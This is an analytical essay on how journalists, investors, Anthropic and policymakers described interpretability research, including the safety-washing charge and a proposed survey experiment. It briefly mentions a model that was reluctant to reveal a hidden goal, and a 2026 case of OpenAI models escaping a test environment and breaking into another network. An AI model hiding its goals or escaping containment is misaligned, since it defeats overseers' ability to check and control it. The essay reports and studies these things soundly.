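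Neither Axios nor VentureBeat quoted anyone from outside Anthropic in their coverage of introspection. Axios quoted only Lindsey, while VentureBeat, in a much longer article, quoted him and Anthropic's chief executive.

VentureBeat also appears to have reused Anthropic's prose. Its introspection story says of the hidden-goal experiment, "although the model was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked directly". The same 12 words introduce the same point in Anthropic's post on circuit tracing from seven months earlier. VentureBeat also kept the post's description of the experiment as recently published, but dropped the company's hedge about future refinement. Schwartz and colleagues used similar evidence when they traced numbers from press releases into newspapers. The match is one sentence in one article, but it is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

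In *「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, Gebru and Bender make the broader accusation that much AI coverage in 2026 repeated, unchanged, the human terms companies use to describe their software. They argue that companies choose such language to make the software seem like an early form of general intelligence, and to shift responsibility for its failures from themselves to the product. They were writing about hacking incidents and mathematics. The charge of repetition also holds up fairly well for interpretability coverage, though reporters often put the words in quotation marks. The charge about motive is harder to support there, because Anthropic's researchers use the same language in technical papers and give reasons for it.

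Reporters also have a reasonable defence. Only Anthropic can run these experiments on Claude, so no outside laboratory can confirm or contradict the results on the day they come out. Attributing a claim to the company, as the Axios headline on introspection does, shows readers where it came from. Reporters can find an independent expert, but that takes time. IBM found one for its website's article on circuit tracing, *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, though the expert was an IBM scientist and the headline was stronger than Anthropic's.

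Interviews can also make a story more cautious. Lindsey told VentureBeat that people should not currently trust models' accounts of their own reasoning, and that for every result in the paper he knew of "some boring linear algebra mechanism" that could produce it. The second remark undercuts the idea of a self-aware machine more than anything in the abstract. Axios used its interview to explain that Lindsey avoids the term "self-awareness" and that the company had no results showing it.

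For the workspace paper, Anthropic made independent reporting easier. It published the outside commentaries with the post, so a reporter on deadline could quote an expert who had already read the paper. Anthropic had chosen the experts, but they were free to disagree with it. In one commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open model. Anthropic also released code so that others could try the method.

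### Two sentences rewritten

Accuracy needn't make a headline longer. The full Tom's Guide headline on the workspace research runs to 26 words and has Claude creating its own "brain space". A version that matches the paper needs 12:

> Anthropic finds patterns in Claude that carry some of its unspoken reasoning

In the revised headline, "patterns" replaces "brain space", a phrase found in neither the paper nor the post. "Some" is necessary because the method misses concepts longer than one token and only approximates the rest. "Carry" is justified because replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer. The original headline's claim that nobody programmed the J-space is correct, but "created its own" makes a by-product of training sound like Claude's decision.

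The opening sentence of the Axios story on introspection has Anthropic's systems learning "not just to reason like humans" but also to express "how they actually think". It could have read:

> Anthropic says two of its Claude models can sometimes detect when researchers plant a concept in their internal activity, but they did so only about one time in five under the best conditions.

The new sentence omits the comparison with human reasoning because Lindsey didn't test it. It also omits "learning" because the experiments compared finished models that Anthropic hadn't trained for the task, and the differences between them followed no simple trend. It keeps the surprising part, that a language model could do this at all.

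## Have these announcements given lawmakers and the public false confidence?

In 2023 the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote a public letter to President Biden about AI. It said that people who want safety guidelines often bring up the black-box problem, the hidden logic of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", ensuring "the integrity of open-source code models". The firm later made the same statement in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, and Martin Casado, one of its partners, also made the claim at a bipartisan forum in the US Senate. Campaigners on AI risk describe the episode in *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, a page on their website If Anyone Builds It.

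The firm was defending open models, which anyone can download. In *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, it told the Lords that academics need such models because they can't afford to build their own, and that "overbearing regulations" risked handing leadership in AI to China. The black box problem complicates this argument, because a developer can't recall an open model that does something nobody foresaw. Openness doesn't solve the problem either, since people can read every number in a model without knowing what the numbers mean.

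Researchers immediately objected to the word "resolved". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that "almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false". When pressed, Casado conceded that the claim wasn't true. The signatories included the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen, and Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research. Carmack later called the claim "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread the statement. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports no known case of anyone involved telling either government about the error.

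Golden Gate Claude can't be to blame for this, because Andreessen Horowitz posted the letter on X on 3 November 2023, more than six months before the chatbot appeared. Anthropic's first SAE paper had come out the previous month. Andreessen Horowitz didn't say which "recent advancements" it meant, so publicity for that paper may have played a part, although the paper was about a toy model with a single layer.

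It is also unclear whether the claim persuaded anyone. The Lords committee told the government in early 2024 that its approach had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). That criticism was welcome to investors, but the committee also wanted an urgent review of the security implications of open and closed models, according to the trade body techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. The committee probably would not have asked for this review if it had believed that recent advances guaranteed the integrity of open models.

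### The safety-washing charge

Safety-washing means presenting work so that a product or company looks safer than the evidence shows. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, raised the possibility of safety-washing on 21 May 2024, the day Anthropic published its paper on Claude 3 Sonnet.

Casper had published ten predictions about the paper on 5 May, each with a probability p, and judged that Anthropic had fulfilled three. Casper's scoring rule gave the paper 1 − p points for each prediction it fulfilled and took away p for each one it didn't. Over all ten, that works out as

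score = 3 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) = −0.74

so the probabilities must have added up to 3.74. Casper had expected between three and four successes and got three, which is a small disappointment. The more serious complaint was about what was missing. Anthropic hadn't taken a harmful behaviour chosen in advance and shown that its features could find and remove it as well as existing methods could.

Casper praised the experiments but thought Anthropic should have been testing its tools on practical tasks instead of continuing to show hand-picked examples. The paper also left out earlier work on "interpretability illusions", in which a neuron seems to stand for one idea in one set of texts and a different idea in another. Peer reviewers might have caught such problems, but Anthropic publishes without peer review and then promotes each paper in enthusiastic posts. Casper suspected that this publicity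 had contributed to the Andreessen Horowitz claim, and had begun to wonder whether the research agenda served the company's image more than safety.

A stronger version of Casper's charge doesn't require that anyone lied. Anthropic sells Claude partly on its reputation for safety. When the company is seen examining its model's "mind", it appears to understand what it is selling, whether or not the examination could find a fault. Caveats do little to change that impression because they only qualify the science. The later tests, in which simpler methods mostly beat SAE features, also bore out Casper's complaint about missing comparisons.

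Other researchers answered Casper within days. One argued that Andreessen Horowitz was responsible for the false claim to governments, since Anthropic's team had always been clear that interpretability was far from solved. Casper agreed this was basically fair, but asked where else officials would get such an idea if not from sweeping statements about interpretable features in large models. Another commenter pointed out that outsiders could run the missing comparisons, but only a company could test whether the method worked on a commercial-size model. Outsiders and companies later divided the work roughly this way.

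The same commenter thought that eye-catching results were important for building excitement about the field. Anthropic ended its May 2024 post by advertising for managers, scientists and engineers. *If Anyone Builds It* guesses that interpretability has about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much money as the work of making AI more capable, in which case the field would need such recruits. The book puts the field between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote it, once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability, and they clearly don't want to reassure the public. But they were supporting the research, not the publicity, and it is unknown whether Golden Gate Claude brought in recruits or money.

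I̶ntent is the weakest part of the charge.

Anthropic itself published the side effects of steering in October 2024, which a company that cared mainly about its image would have had little reason to do. Casper and several Anthropic researchers, including Batson and Lindsey, also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long review of what the field can't yet do.

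### What Amodei told the public

The best evidence against the charge comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, a month after the circuit-tracing announcement, he wrote that people are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He thought they were right to be concerned, and called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

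He also acknowledged that researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, out of what he expected to be millions. Even a complete list of features and circuits wouldn't by itself make AI safer, he wrote, because there was still "a gap from abstract theory to practical value". The closest thing to a practical success was an exercise in which several teams diagnosed a fault planted in a model, some with help from interpretability tools.

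Amodei was less modest about numbers in the essay, writing that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a figure that includes dead features. He also thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. By that estimate, the researchers had found about 3% of them, or closer to 1% without the dead features.

"The Urgency of Interpretability" is most confident about the future. Amodei thought the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, and he gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He worried that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" might arrive first, in 2026 or 2027. Readers could understand the field's current limits from the essay and still come away quite confident about its progress.

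His policy proposals followed from the same mixture. He thought it was too early to legally require companies to scan their models, since nobody could yet say what the law should specify, so he preferred requiring them to disclose their safety practices. He also wanted export controls on chips to China, so that democracies could use part of a one- or two-year lead to work on interpretability. These proposals suit an American AI company, but they could still be right.

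Some critics object to the admission that nobody understands how AI systems work. *The Black Box Myth*, published in Tech Policy Press, accepts that Amodei was right about the connections between neurons, which engineers can't yet edit at will, but denies that this means nobody knows how the systems work. The distinction matters because engineers know how they built and trained a model, and "nobody understands AI" can sound like an excuse for whatever the model does.

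### What Anthropic told businesses and officials

Anthropic also opens its information sheet for businesses by admitting that nobody understands how large language models work. It qualifies most of the benefits it lists with "might" or "could". It can "picture" using its techniques to warn that a model is being deceptive, but says they need a lot more work before they are practically viable.

The section on regulation drops the hedging and promises an audit trail. Anthropic names financial services as a customer for this. Amodei's essay is more sober about the same industry. It says that the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, and that the inability to see inside models is a legal barrier to using them.

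Circuit tracing is the closest Anthropic has come to such a trail, but in 2025 it was still far off. If a bank made 1,000 lending decisions a day, each as simple as the short prompts in the research, tracing them all at one to two hours per prompt would take 125 to 250 people working eight-hour days. At the researchers' own success rate, those people would get a satisfying insight into about 250 of the decisions.

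Three days after the May 2024 paper, the National Law Review gave lawyers an even stronger version of the claim in an article headlined *Researchers Announce Breakthrough in AI Audit Capabilities* (2024). Anthropic hadn't mentioned audits in its post. Readers of legal trade news advise companies on compliance, so an error there could do more damage than one in a general newspaper.

At the foot of the May 2024 post, Anthropic linked to a "Policy Memo" for officials, which may be the summary that TIME quoted that day. In the summary, as Perrigo reported, Anthropic wrote that manipulating features "may provide a promising avenue for directly impacting the safety of AI models", and suggested that suppressing some of them might prevent jailbreaks. These statements are optimistic, but they don't claim that the problem was solved.

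By 2026, Anthropic was writing about the benefits of interpretability in the present tense rather than the conditional. Its website describes techniques that put a model's inner workings into plain language, "making it easier to detect unsafe behavior or dishonest reasoning". That may well be true, but an official can't tell from it how much dishonest reasoning the techniques miss.

### Do officials think the problem is solved?

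Policymakers heard about the research. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, often discussed new safety results with them. *A "Scaling Monosemanticity" Explainer*, by Ryzhenkov and Volkov, condenses the group's notes on Anthropic's paper. Batson explained the 2024 and 2025 research to an audience of lawyers and policy specialists on a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025).

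Officials continued to describe AI as a black box in their own documents. A House of Commons committee did so on 28 May 2024, a week after Anthropic's paper. In an announcement on Wired-Gov, the committee called the black box perhaps the most far-reaching challenge in governing AI and said that if nobody could view a model's chain of reasoning, regulators needed stronger tests of its outputs. The members had presumably finished most of their report before the paper came out, so this shows only that earlier publicity hadn't convinced them.

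In July 2025, more than a year after Golden Gate Claude, the White House wrote in its AI Action Plan that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint*, 2025). According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the plan proposed a research programme on interpretability and control under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The administration justified the programme by saying that unpredictable systems are difficult to use in national security.

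Think tanks used Anthropic's publicity in a way one wouldn't expect from the safety-washing charge. The American Enterprise Institute's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes a paragraph from the May 2024 post on mapping Claude's mind, in which Anthropic says that people mostly treat AI models as a black box. The report offers the quotation as proof that even the designers don't fully understand the models.

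The Federation of American Scientists memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues for more interpretability research and cites circuit tracing and OpenAI's SAE research as milestones. It still calls the most advanced systems black boxes and warns that interpretability is trailing behind capabilities. However, it wrongly presents Amodei's personal bet on 5 to 10 years as something that "AI companies project". This makes a guess sound like an industry forecast, although the memo uses it to argue for urgency.

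Politicians have meanwhile grown more alarmed for other reasons. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, who said at a House hearing in June 2025 that nobody should release advanced AI "until we know it's safe". The House of Lords debated in January 2026 whether AI would stay controllable, after the head of MI5 warned of systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Hansard, 2026). In August 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another organisation's network, US senators wrote in a letter that the government "cannot be passive" (Senator Warner's office, 2026).

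None of these people treated the black box problem as solved, and Andreessen Horowitz's claim remains the only clear case of anyone telling lawmakers that it was. But an official reassured by the headlines would have less reason to call a hearing or write a report, and so would not appear in documents like these.

In its 2026 policy framework, Anthropic proposes that developers test for dangerous capabilities, bring in independent evaluators and disclose incidents. Developers could do all of this without interpretability, and Anthropic doesn't ask governments to rely on it.

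### What the polls can tell us

The American public doesn't look reassured. In October 2026, the polling partnership AP-NORC found widespread worry about AI, as did Our World in Data when it compared surveys the next month.

Readers had also seen plenty of news at odds with the headline "scientists map a language model's brain". Thirteen months after running it, Axios published *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a column in which "the scariest AI reality" was that the heads of the largest AI companies all agree their models are a black box.

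These polls show that the public is not broadly calm about AI. They can't show whether interpretability news made anyone calmer, because nobody knows how worried the same people would have been without it. A real effect could also be far too small for a poll to detect. If 5% of adults saw such a headline and each became 10 percentage points less likely to report concern, the national figure would fall by half a point, well within an ordinary poll's margin of error.

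Asking people how worried they are about AI in general also won't detect false confidence in a particular safeguard. Someone can fear for human survival and still believe, wrongly, that Anthropic can check whether Claude is lying. The news might even reduce confidence, since reporters open many of these stories by explaining that nobody understands AI, which some readers will be learning for the first time.

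An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a real interpretability story under its original headline, the same story under a headline that matches the paper, the original headline alone, or an unrelated technology story. They would then ask factual questions with known answers, such as whether a company can look inside a chatbot and reliably tell that it is hiding something. Earlier experiments on caveats in science news instead measured how cautious the scientists seemed. Researchers would also ask participants how much they trust the company, whether they want AI regulated, and whether they would act on a chatbot's medical advice.

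If 40% of the people who read the unrelated story wrongly believed that companies could detect a lie, researchers would need about 1,500 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a rise to 45%. They should ask the questions again a few weeks later, because an effect that fades within days matters much less than one that lasts. Legislative staff would be harder to recruit in such numbers, but their mistakes could end up in law, and even a few hundred of them would be enough to reveal a large effect.
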